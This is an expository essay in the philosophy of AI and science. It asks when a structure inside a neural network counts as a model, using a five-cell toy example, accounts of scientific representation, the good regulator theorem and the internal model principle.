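# When an internal representation counts as a model: representing, explaining, predicting and responding to intervention

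## The question and the four conditions

An internal model is a structure inside a mind or machine that stands in for something outside it. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic account in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out several actions there, choose the best and react to a danger before it arrives. Shipbuilders similarly tow scale-model hulls through tanks because experiments on full-sized liners cost too much. The overview *What are mental models?* credits the idea to an earlier thinker, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as drawing a diagram in the mind and inspecting it.

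Craik also described how such a thing could work, dividing prediction into three steps. A thinker translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from these, and translates the result back into an expectation about the process. Machines can do the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it added oscillations of several frequencies so that its output rose and fell with the water at a given place. Craik defined a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, in whatever respects are under consideration. He put this forward as a hypothesis about brains, admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty, and expected every model to break down somewhere because it differs from its original.

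We know the tide predictor contains a model of the tide because its builders put one there. Artificial neural networks are harder to judge. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a network as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are its activations, and no engineer decides in advance what they will represent.

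An internal structure is a pattern in a network's activations that is a candidate for being a model. It may be the value of one unit, or a direction or subspace in the space that the activations span. Its target is whatever it is supposed to be a model of. Investigators usually look for such structures by training a probe, a simple and most often linear function that reads a property of the target from the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a well-known case. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit whose value showed whether a review was favourable as accurately as the best methods of the time. Li and colleagues treat the unit as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. They also note that Donnelly and Roegiest questioned in 2019 how much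 the unit matters to the network's predictions, with unclear results, so we can read the reviewer's mood from the unit but remain unsure what the unit does.

Good performance does not settle such questions. Li and colleagues point out that a programmer could write a table listing every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe and the resulting board. A program that used the table would never make a mistake, but it would be odd to credit it with a model of the game. The difference matters mostly in cases nobody has tried yet. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect until the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, and then its performance collapsed. The earlier success had guaranteed little about how the network would handle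 changed streets. The network may have relied on heuristics, rules that give right answers in many cases without tracking the state of the target. But the collapse alone does not prove that it lacked a street map, since a system can have a good map and be bad at finding detours.

The claim that a network has a map of Manhattan can be substantial or merely a story. A story is an account that fits past observations but does not rule out any result in new or altered cases. Someone who says the network has a map when its directions are good, and says the map got confused when they fail, is telling a story.

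An internal structure must meet four conditions to count as a model. It must represent a target, so that its states stand for states of the target and can misrepresent them. It must explain behaviour, so that what the system does follows from what the structure contains. It must support predictions about cases beyond those that first suggested the account. Finally, it must respond to intervention, so that changing it from outside has the effects its content implies. Philosophers of science have long discussed the first three as things that scientific models do. The fourth comes from theories of causation that identify a cause by what changes when someone manipulates it.

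### A row of five cells

A small example illustrates the conditions. A marker starts in cell 2 of a row of cells numbered 0 to 4. Each move, L or R, shifts the marker one cell left or right, unless that would push it off the row, in which case it stays put. A network takes the moves as input and outputs the marker's cell.

Two internal structures could lie behind its reports. One holds the marker's position. The other holds a count, namely 2 + R − L, where R and L are the numbers of right and left moves so far. After R, R, R, L the marker has gone from 2 to 3 to 4, stayed at 4 and come back to 3. The position is 3, and the count is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. Every wasted push at the right end puts the count one step too high, and every wasted push at the left end one step too low:

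count − position = (wasted pushes at the right end) − (wasted pushes at the left end).

On runs that never push against an end, the two agree exactly.

The disagreement is easy to miss. The raw count is wrong on four of the sixteen possible runs of four moves. On two of those it gives 6 or −2, which are not cells, and a network that trimmed its counts to the range from 0 to 4 would report the right cell. Of the four-move runs, such a network would err only on R, R, R, L and its mirror image, and it would make no errors on shorter runs. An observer who had tested it only on runs of up to three moves would have seen no errors and would have no grounds for saying "it tracks the marker" rather than "it counts".

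In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 19 tasks. One task used a row much like this one, where a move past either end has no effect. On every task, their best networks named the successive states with more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of 100 moves. Inside a network trained on the row, the researchers found components that pick out the marker's most recent visit to an end. Starting from that end and adding up the later moves gives the right cell, so a network can be correct without updating the marker's position one move at a time. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their networks work in exactly this way.

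Their evidence for counting comes from a different task, in which the network had to say whether a sequence held an odd or an even number of 1s. The network was less accurate when that number had rarely come up in training, as one would expect if it first counts the 1s and then looks up whether the total is odd. This is some evidence that a real network can work by counting, though it is not a finding about the row.

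*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also used a row of up to five cells, but the marker started at one end and the data left out every move that would have run off the row. A count that started at the correct number would therefore always equal the position, so you could not tell from a network's accuracy on those runs which of the two it tracked. With five cells, each network's top-ranked next move was legal 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then trained the networks further on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the cell, and the networks often gave different answers for runs that ended in the same cell. Their perfect legality had therefore been weak evidence that they would rely on the cell in new tasks.

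### Two readings of each condition

"The structure supports prediction" can mean that the structure lets the network predict the marker, or that it lets an investigator predict the network. All four conditions have the same ambiguity. A condition's *reading about the target* specifies what the structure must let the system do with its target, and its *reading about the network* specifies what citing the structure must let an investigator do with the network.

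| Condition | Reading about the target | Reading about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Represents | The network can keep track of the marker by means of the structure. | An investigator can say which cell a given set of activations stands for. |
| Explains | The structure accounts for what the marker does, such as its halt at the ends. | Citing the structure accounts for the network's report. |
| Predicts | The network can work out where the marker will go next. | An investigator can work out what the network will report next. |
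| Responds to intervention | If someone lifts the marker into another cell, the structure yields the right consequences. | If someone alters the structure, the report changes to match. |

Authors tend to have one reading in mind without saying which. Craik's organism predicts events in the world, so his claim is about the target. Vafa and colleagues also use "explain" about the target when they contrast Kepler, whose ellipses predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly, with Newton, whose laws also accounted for why the planets follow them. Millière and Buckner mean the network when they ask that altering a representation should change the system's behaviour in an intelligible way. In their example of grammatical number, the network should start to get its verbs wrong if an experimenter removes the information that a subject is singular. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*,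 Ladyman and Nefdt use both readings of "intervention". They cite successful manipulation of a target system as a sign that a model represents causal structure, and soon afterwards give changes to a network's own activations as an example of what manipulation can teach.

The readings give different results for the row of cells. Suppose a network computes its reports from the trimmed count. An investigator who knows this can predict every report, including the mistaken 4 after R, R, R, L, and can use the count to explain that mistake. The count therefore succeeds on the reading about the network but fails on the reading about the target, because the marker is in cell 3.

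Now suppose that the same network also holds the marker's true position in its activations, but nothing downstream uses it. A probe would read the position correctly on every run, but the position would not help predict the network's errors. It would be a more accurate model of the row than the count, but only the count would influence the report. People who say that a network has a model usually mean something stronger, that a single structure both represents the marker correctly and governs the report.

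Changing the structure's value does not always reveal whether it represents a position or a count. If we set it to 1, the network outputs cell 1 in either case. The difference appears when later inputs update the new value. If we set it to 4 and feed in R and then L, a position stays at 4 and then drops to 3, while a count rises to 5 and then returns to 4.

### World models, and networks as models

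Much of the current debate about this uses the term "world model". In the broadest sense, a world model is an internal structure that models the environment or process that produced the system's inputs. Beyond that, usage varies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls the term "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" (Fortune, 2026), and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes the definition as still open to debate.

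Part of the disagreement is about how much the structure must do. Li and colleagues require only that some simple function recover the state of the world from the activations, with further checks to rule out trivial cases. The structure need not simulate what actions would do. In the row example, the structure only has to hold the current cell. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also requires the state to change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and to reflect the consequences of actions.

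Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) set an even stricter standard in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They call a world model faithful if it represents every distinct state of the environment differently, and if updating the internal state for an action gives the same result as taking the action and encoding the state that follows. A structure that holds 4 and receives R must stay at 4, as the marker does. They tested three leading systems on three deliberately simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and found that none solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. Some earned high rewards even though their internal predictions became inaccurate within a few steps.

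Millière and Buckner propose a minimal definition that draws on both readings. They define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of its target domain and affects the network's behaviour.

As Li and colleagues point out, some authors use "world model" for an entire network that simulates an environment, and such a network need not contain a world model in Li and colleagues' own sense. A separate question is whether scientists can use a whole network as a model of something. Ladyman and Nefdt argue that large language models are good scientific models of the text they are trained on and, with more reservations, of some aspects of human language. Their question is about a network that a linguist uses as a model, whereas Craik's is about a part of a system that the system itself uses as a model. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a network could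 predict text well enough to be useful to a linguist without containing any structure that models grammar, and a network of no scientific interest could contain an excellent model of a row of five cells.

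## What makes something a model in science

The first of the four conditions is that a model represents its target. Philosophers of science have worked out what this involves for models that people deliberately build, such as the scale hulls that Craik mentioned. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, discuss a shipbuilder who must choose a new engine for the ocean liner SS Monterey. She needs to know how much resistance the ship will meet at a given speed, so she tows a 1:100 model through a tank and measures the resistance it meets.

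She cannot simply multiply the result by 100. The nineteenth-century British engineer William Froude realised that water resists a hull in two main ways, through friction and through the waves that the hull makes. He dragged planks with various surfaces through a tank and arrived at a formula for friction:

R = f × S × V^1.825

Here S is the wetted area, V is the speed, and f is a coefficient that depends on the hull's roughness and length. To find the wave resistance, the shipbuilder needs the model. A ship and its model make the same pattern of waves when their speeds are proportional to the square roots of their lengths, so a 1:100 model must travel at a tenth of the ship's speed. At these speeds, their wave resistances are proportional to the amounts of water they displace, so the ship's wave resistance is a million times that of an exact 1:100 model.

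Suppose the liner has to sail at 20 knots. The shipbuilder tows the model at 2 knots and measures a resistance of 2 newtons. Using the formula, she calculates that 1.5 newtons come from friction. The other 0.5 newtons come from waves, so the liner will meet a wave-making resistance of 500,000 newtons. She then adds the liner's friction, which she calculates with the same formula.

On the simplest account, given by Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, this piece of wood is a model of the liner because somebody decided it is. A salt shaker can likewise represent Madagascar if someone at the dinner table stipulates that it does. But nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker, and the shipbuilder made the hull to learn about the liner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) therefore requires any account of scientific representation to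 explain surrogative reasoning, the practice of drawing conclusions about a target by reasoning about its model.

Three of its other tests also matter here. An account must allow for misrepresentation. If the shipbuilder had no plans of the liner and towed a barrel instead, the barrel would be a bad model of the liner, but still a model of it. An account must also explain why the hull represents the liner but not the reverse. Finally, it must make sense of models whose target does not exist, such as a scale model of a ship that nobody ever builds, or the old models of the ether, the medium once thought to carry light.

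### Similarity and shared structure

Similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. On the simplest similarity view, M represents T if and only if M and T are similar. Any two things are similar in some way, so a better version requires similarity in the relevant respects and to the relevant degree. The hull meets this condition because it has the liner's shape. But the liner resembles the hull just as much as the hull resembles the liner, so the condition also implies that the liner represents the hull. The barrel lacks the liner's shape, so the condition makes it no model at all rather than a bad one. It also excludes models of ships that nobody builds, because there is nothing for them to resemble. Similarity can also occur without representation. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, but the trail is not a picture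 of Churchill, whom the ant has never seen.

Ronald Giere answered most of these objections by adding a user. On the resulting account, M represents T if and only if an agent uses M to represent T, for some purpose, by proposing the hypothesis that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. The hypothesis may be false, so the barrel counts as a model again. The hypothesis also gives the relation a direction. A ship that does not exist is still a problem, because no one can make a straightforward hypothesis about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the agent now makes M a representation, while similarity only affects what kind of representation it is or how accurate it is. The shipbuilder's conclusion is also hard to describe as a similarity, since it relates two very different forces, half a newton and 500,000 newtons.

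Other philosophers explain representation as a match between structures. A structure here is a set of objects with relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair their objects one to one so that a relation holds among objects in the first exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the second. On the simplest structural account, a model M represents a target T if and only if M's structure is isomorphic to T's.

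In the tank, the objects could be the speeds at which the hull travels, each paired with a speed ten times as great for the liner. If the hull meets twice as much wave-making resistance at one speed as at another, so does the liner at the paired speeds. The pairing preserves every such ratio. But the shipbuilder cannot work out how powerful an engine to buy from the ratios alone. She also needs the factor of a million, which comes from Froude's rule about displacement.

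Isomorphism fails the same tests as similarity. It is symmetric, so if the hull is isomorphic to the liner, the liner is isomorphic to the hull. It also excludes models with the wrong structure, and nothing can be isomorphic to a ship that does not exist. Matching structures are also very easy to find, which causes further problems. Few philosophers have defended the simple version. Newton da Costa, Steven French and others prefer partial structures, which can leave undefined whether a relation holds among some objects, and they require only a partial isomorphism. A model can then omit some of its target's relations, but it is less clear that it can distort them. French and Otávio Bueno also accept that representation depends on how people use a model. Once a user proposes the isomorphism as a hypothesis, the structural account has the same strengths and weaknesses as Giere's.

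### Inference and interpretation

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez starts from surrogative reasoning instead of looking for a relation that explains it. On his account, A represents B only if A's "representational force" points towards B and A allows competent and informed agents to draw specific inferences about B. Representational force is A's capacity to lead such an agent to think of B. It depends on how people intend to use A, so a spiral staircase can represent a spring for one person and DNA for another.

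The word "specific" excludes inferences that any other sign would support equally well. Suppose two pens on a sheet of paper stand for two ships on the sea. We can infer from them that the ships might collide. We could not infer this if the paper stood for the ships and the pens for the sea.

Both the hull and the barrel meet these conditions, because a correctly drawn inference can still have a false conclusion. The force runs only from model to target, and Suárez does not require the target to exist. His account therefore passes the tests of misrepresentation, direction and missing targets. It passes the test of surrogative reasoning only by requiring such reasoning, without explaining what makes it possible. Suárez does not think there is a general explanation. Some further relation, perhaps similarity or isomorphism, will usually hold between model and target, but it will vary from case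 to case.

Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, objects that this makes surrogative reasoning as mysterious as soothsaying. On his account, a model M represents a target T for a user if and only if the user interprets M in terms of T. In the usual kind of interpretation, which he calls analytic, the user takes M to denote T and pairs the relevant objects, relations and functions in M one to one with those in T. These pairings give the user rules of inference. For example, if two objects in M stand in some relation, the user may infer that their counterparts in T stand in the paired relation.

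Contessa calls an inference valid if it follows the rules, and sound if its conclusion is also true. Someone using a 1930s map of the London Underground can validly infer that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus. Victoria Line trains now connect them, so the inference is unsound. The old map misrepresents today's network in this respect, which it can do only if it represents the network.

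Some errors are harder for Contessa's definition to accommodate. Suppose green on a map stands for forest, but loggers have since cut down every tree in the area. The interpretation now pairs green with a property the area doesn't have, and Elay Shech argues that Contessa's definition does not allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the objection relies on a very strict reading. Contessa says that someone could use Aristotle's model of the cosmos to predict a star's position without believing that its crystal spheres denote anything. It is also unclear what the user of a model with no target would take it to denote. One-to-one pairing is also difficult for the Ising model, which physicists use to study how a metal becomes magnetic, because the model contains infinitely many sites and a metal bar contains finitely many molecules.

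### Denotation, exemplification, keys and imputation

Nguyen and Frigg designed their account for such mismatches. They define a model as an object together with an interpretation, which pairs features of the object with features of some domain. The economists Phillips and Newlyn, for example, built a machine of pipes, tanks and pumps to model an economy. Under its interpretation, a flow of water is a flow of money and the setting of a valve is a tax rate. A litre of water might count as a million units of currency. The model M represents a target T if and only if it meets four conditions:

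- **Denotation.** M denotes T, much as a name denotes its bearer.
- **Exemplification.** M has certain features, at least under its interpretation, and also refers to them. A paint swatch in a shop exemplifies its colour but not its weight.
- **Keying up.** M comes with a key, a rule that converts the exemplified features into features that T might have.
- **Imputation.** M ascribes at least one of the converted features to T.

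The model hull denotes the liner. In the tank it exemplifies its wave-making resistance, not its colour, but it would not exemplify that resistance in a travel agent's window. Froude's rule is the key that converts the model's resistance into a figure for the liner, and the shipbuilder imputes the resulting 500,000 newtons to the liner. The liner may not have that resistance, in which case the model misrepresents it. A model of a ship that nobody builds denotes nothing and so has no target to represent, but it is still a model because its interpretation makes it a portrayal of a ship.

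The account leaves scientists to fill in the key. If the shipbuilder had multiplied by 100, she would still have met all four conditions, but the hull would have represented the liner badly. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that the account cannot distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Meeting the conditions makes something a representation, but we need separate grounds for trusting it.

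| Account | Surrogative reasoning | Misrepresentation | Direction | No existing target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in relevant respects | Explains it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Similarity proposed by a user (Giere) | Explains it | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Isomorphism | Explains it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Isomorphism proposed by a user | Explains it | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Suárez | Requires it without explaining it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
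| Contessa | Explains it | Disputed | Passes | Unclear |
| Nguyen and Frigg | Explains it | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Idealisation and adequacy for purpose

A model does not have to be a copy of its target. Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges wrote satires about mapmakers whose map was as large as the country and therefore useless. In most models, scientists also idealise the target, meaning that they deliberately simplify or distort it.

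Nguyen and Frigg give the example of a stunt planner who wants a car to jump across Tower Bridge while its two leaves are partly raised. She imagines a perfect sphere that moves up a slope in a vacuum, and calculates the minimum speed at which it will clear the gap:

v = √(g · l · (1 − cos α) / sin 2α)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the bridge and α is the angle of the leaves. With a length of 60 metres and an angle of 30 degrees, the sphere needs a speed of about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres per hour.

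A real car is not a sphere, and it meets air resistance. The planner can still rely on the result if the resistance is small and the car's path gets arbitrarily close to the path in a vacuum as the resistance approaches zero. Nguyen and Frigg call this kind of reasoning a limit key, and mathematicians can prove that it works for the jump. It fails for a function that equals 2 at zero and 1 everywhere else, because the value at zero differs from the value at every other point, however close. An idealised model can mislead in the same way even when the idealisation seems small.

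Wendy Parker has argued that we should judge a model by its adequacy for purpose, meaning whether it is good enough for a particular use. The vacuum model is adequate for a heavy car at moderate speed but very poor for a sheet of cardboard. The Underground map is adequate for choosing a train but not for estimating the distance between neighbouring stations. In the row of five cells, the count of moves is adequate for any run that never pushes against an end. So an inaccurate internal structure may still be a model, and we cannot reject the count merely because it sometimes gives the wrong cell. We could describe it as an idealised model of the marker's position that leaves out the ends of the row, provided that something makes it about that position.

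### Models that need stories

The contrast between a model and a story looks less clear in scientific practice. Mary Morgan, a historian of economics, and Stephan Hartmann, a philosopher of physics, have argued that scientists need stories to use their models. An economist's equations alone don't determine which question they answer, so she has to tell a story in which, say, a government raises a tax, and then use the equations to work out the consequences. Hartmann argued that physicists who study particles such as protons value a model partly for the story that connects it to the underlying theory.

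Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation relies heavily on the story told about it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) describes the model as a grid with two types of symbol, each of which prefers a certain share of its neighbours, perhaps a third, to be of its own type. Dissatisfied symbols move, and segregated patterns appear. Schelling called these patterns neighbourhoods, but he didn't try to show that the grid resembled a real city. The economist Robert Sugden compares the credibility of such models to that of a realistic novel, whose events never happened but could have. Even so, people learned from the grid, which undermined the belief that segregated housing must result from strong racist preferences or systemic discrimination.

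Models can therefore involve stories too, but a model's rules constrain its story. Schelling could call the symbols whatever he liked, but once he had fixed the rule, he could not choose whether they would segregate. Nothing similar constrains the story about the network's confused street map.

A model's interpretation and key must also be fixed before the result is known. If the shipbuilder chose her multiplier after the liner's sea trials, she could make the hull in the tank match whatever the trials had shown. The hull would then be a story in the earlier sense, even though it is a solid object. The same problem arises when an investigator decides what a direction in a network's activations stands for only after seeing the outputs.

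Some philosophers doubt that representation should be central. *Representation and Artefactualism* (Sartori, 2026) defends the role of representation against artefactualists, who emphasise that models are artefacts. *Models and Representation* (Frigg and Nguyen, 2017) accepts that scientists also use models for other purposes, such as constructing theories, and sees no conflict between these uses and representation.

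### The missing user

The structures inside a neural network have no user to interpret them, which matters more for some accounts of representation than for others. *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation* (Chakravartty, 2009) distinguishes informational views, which emphasise objective relations such as similarity and isomorphism, from functional views, which emphasise what people do with a model. Objective relations can hold between a network's activations and the world without an observer. But these relations alone don't explain why a model represents its target and not the reverse, or how a model can misrepresent, and the proposed fixes for these problems rely on a user.

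Several authors insist that the user is essential to representation. Bas van Fraassen holds that a thing represents only if someone uses, makes or takes it to represent something. Contessa says that a thing is a representation only for somebody, not in its own right. Nguyen and Frigg write that a model imputes features to its target, but they explain in a footnote that this is shorthand for the user doing so.

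Only one of Suárez's two conditions for representation requires a user. That condition, representational force, depends on people's intentions, and the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his 2024 book, *Inference and Representation*, stresses that nothing in the source or the target fixes it. The other condition requires a model to have an internal structure that would let an informed agent draw the right inferences. A model can have this structure even if no such agent exists. A network's activations could meet this condition.

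The activations could be a model for an investigator who uses them without being a model for the network. She can draw conclusions about the marker from a probe's readings, just as the shipbuilder draws conclusions from the hull, but the probe may be reading a position that the network never uses.

The rest of the network is a better candidate for the user, and it can do some of what a user does. Testing a model hull in a towing tank makes its resistance relevant and its colour irrelevant. In a network, later layers respond to some features of the activations and not to others, so no one has to choose which features are relevant. A stable relation between activations and cells can serve as the key, and an investigator can discover this relation and check it on new runs.

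Denotation and imputation are harder to replace, because later layers do not intend or stipulate anything. Callender and Cohen would trace a model's power to represent to its users' mental states. That may work for model ships, but it assumes what we are trying to explain when we ask what makes something in a mind a model.

When the count is 4 and the marker is in cell 3 of the row of five cells, the count is correct if it stands for the number of moves made and wrong if it stands for the marker's cell. A person using the count could tell us which she meant. In a network, some fact about the network or its history would have to determine what the count stands for, and theories of mental representation are attempts to identify that fact.

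## Why a matching structure is not enough

Almost any system matches almost any target if we can pair up their states however we like. So matching a target is not enough for an internal structure to represent it, though the idea is appealing because a match doesn't require a user.

The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the world behind our perceptions. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge. We can pair five coins from five different pockets with cells 0 to 4, and call two coins neighbours if their cells are next to each other. The coins are then isomorphic to the row, as any other five objects would be if we paired them the same way. So if we learn only that some relation gives the coins the structure of the row, we learn only that there are five coins. We would learn more if someone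 named the relation first, for instance lying side by side on a table, but then we would know more than structure.

Putnam made a similar argument about systems that change over time. He claimed in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them (reported in Ma and Kanai, 2026, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*). The row of five cells is such a machine, with ten rules, one for each combination of a cell and a move. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 20 to 24 degrees, one degree at a time, while the marker moves R, R, R, L through cells 2, 3, 4, 4 and 3. If 20 degrees stands for cell 2, 21 for cell 3, 22 and 23 for cell 4, and 24 for cell 3, the rock goes through the marker's states in the right order.

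The pairing fails on other runs. The moves R, R, R, L use only four of the ten rules. If the last move had been R, the marker would have stayed in cell 4, but the rock would still have warmed to 24 degrees, which stands for cell 3. The philosopher David Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions in runs that never took place.

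Chalmers showed that a system with a reliable clock and a dial can meet this requirement for any automaton that receives no inputs, because we can group the system's states afterwards to suit the automaton. He therefore required the parts to match as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain that the states of his automata are lists of values. The physical system must divide into suitable parts, and the causal relations among those parts must mirror the automaton's transitions. To represent a marker's position on a chessboard, one part would have to hold the column and another the row, and a sideways move would have to change only the part that holds the column. Causal relations are less arbitrary than labels. In an example from Ma and Kanai, engineers choose to call a certain voltage "1", but whether that voltage opens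 a gate depends on the transistor.

Chalmers's conditions specify when a system carries out a computation, but not what the computation is about. A lift in a five-storey building goes up or down one floor at the press of a button, and stays put if someone presses "up" on the top floor. It follows all ten rules of the row, even in runs nobody has tried, but it is not a model of the marker unless someone uses it as one.

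### The good regulator theorem

Perhaps a matching structure counts as a model if the system could not do its job without it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof of such a need, and concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics have cited the theorem as support for internal models.

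The theorem's main variables are the state of the system that needs regulating (S), what the regulator does (R), and the outcome (Z). R and S together determine Z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S covers the bird and the gun, R covers the events in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. Conant and Ashby hold the probabilities of the states of S fixed and describe a regulator by p(R | S), the probability of each response in each state.

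One might expect success to mean that Z falls within a set of good outcomes. Conant and Ashby discuss this definition but use entropy in the proof:

H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. An optimal regulator makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as small as possible.

For example, suppose the marker is in cell 2 and someone shoves it one cell to the left or right with equal probability. The regulator then shoves it one cell too. If the regulator picks a direction at random, the marker ends up in cell 2 half the time and in cells 0 and 4 a quarter of the time each, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If the regulator always shoves the opposite way, the marker always ends up in cell 2 and the entropy is 0.

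The proof first shows that, in any given state, all the responses an optimal regulator might make lead to the same outcome. Suppose that two of its responses led to different outcomes. We could make one response slightly more likely and the other slightly less, choosing the direction that makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal.

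Every possible response in a given state leads to the same outcome, so we can pick one response for each state and have the regulator always make it. The outcomes stay the same, and the response becomes a function of the state, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator. They count it as a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping h".

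The paper's title claims more than this. A regulator with two hands could pick one at random for each shove and do just as well, but the state would not determine which hand it used. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators are not models and call them unnecessarily complex. They have shown only that if there are optimal regulators, at least one is a function of the system. The philosopher Imran Thobani doubts that this one must be the simplest to build, since removing noise from a device may take extra work. He also notes, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, that a regulator could minimise entropy by forcing the same bad outcome every time, so an airport where every plane crashes would count as no worse regulated than one where every plane lands safely.

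The function h can also be constant. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. S is the position of the hole and R is the putter's angle, from 60 to 120 degrees. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, because a constant counts as a function of any variable, but the putter does not model that position.

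Harder tasks do rule out constant functions, so a defender of the theorem can say that the putter succeeds only because its task is so easy. For example, when someone shoves the marker, a regulator that always shoves left leaves it in cell 0 or cell 2, so an optimal regulator has to respond differently to the two shoves. But harder tasks require only the distinctions that affect the outcome, and a simple reflex can make those. According to John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the proof shows that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then chooses a response, but the regulator itself need not reconstruct anything internally.

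Conant and Ashby admitted that one could seemingly make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting what "isomorphism" or "model" means.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more demanding theorem, the internal model principle. Its informal version, as Wonham (2018) gives it in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, is that any controller which tracks a signal well has inside it a model of the process behind that signal. For example, a controller that tracks a signal which jumps to a new constant value often contains an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. Once the errors stop, the sum stays constant, so the controller can keep producing a constant output.

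Wonham divides the world into an exosystem, which produces the signals or disturbances, a controller, and a plant, which is the thing under control. He proves the version of the principle that Thobani criticises from four assumptions:

- **Internal stability.** The exosystem's state determines the states of the controller and the plant, at least once the system has settled down.
- **Exosystem detectability.** While regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states is enough to work out the exosystem's initial state.
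- **Perfect regulation.** The whole system eventually remains within a set of target states.
- **Error feedback.** While the system is in a target state, the controller's next state depends only on its current state. The thought is that an outside signal drives the controller only when there is an error to correct.

From these it follows that the controller meets two criteria, which the principle takes to define an internal model. The controller is *autonomous*, meaning that a single rule takes each of its states to the next. There is also an *injective mapping* from exosystem states to controller states, so different exosystem states always go with different controller states. If f is this mapping, then

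f(next exosystem state) = next controller state after f(current exosystem state).

Someone who knew f could therefore follow the exosystem by watching only the controller.

Autonomy follows directly from error feedback and perfect regulation. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves that the mapping from world states to controller states is injective. Suppose two different world states corresponded to the same controller state. An autonomous controller would then go through the same sequence of states in both cases, and nobody could tell from the sequence which state the world had started in. That contradicts detectability. Much of the conclusion is therefore already in the assumptions. According to the post, the match also runs both ways, so the environment models the controller as much as the controller models the environment. The same symmetry was a problem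 for isomorphism as an account of scientific models.

If the hole can be in different places, a putter fixed at 63 degrees fails the second criterion, because its state never changes. Thobani argues that the criteria are still too weak, using a bicycle's suspension as an example. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, the controller is the suspension spring, and the plant is the frame. The ground's state is its current height h and its next change in height, Δh. At each step, h changes by Δh, and then Δh halves if its size was at least 0.1 and otherwise becomes 0. Regulation is perfect when the frame is no longer moving up or down, which happens exactly when the ground is level.

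Suppose the ground starts at height 0 with a change of 0.4. Its successive heights are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and then it stays at 0.75. Thobani assumes that the spring has a different length for each height of the ground. If it is 30 centimetres long at height 0 and shortens by 10 centimetres for each unit of height, its successive lengths are 30, 26, 24, 23 and 22.5 centimetres. The spring's state is its length and its next change in length. Different states of the ground correspond to different states of the spring, so the mapping is injective. Since the ground follows a rule, the spring's states follow one too, which satisfies autonomy.

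The step from height to length is doubtful for a real bicycle, because on level ground the spring carries the same weight at any altitude and should return to the same length. A spring squeezed between the ground and a fixed ceiling would easily repair the example, since it would have a different length for each height and would meet both criteria.

Thobani gives two reasons why the spring is not a model of the ground. First, nothing in the suspension uses the spring's length to predict the ground's height or to choose a response. The length changes because the ground pushes on the spring. Second, the spring cannot run offline. If we took it off the bicycle, it would no longer show how the ground would have risen, because it gets all its information about the ground from the ground itself at each moment.

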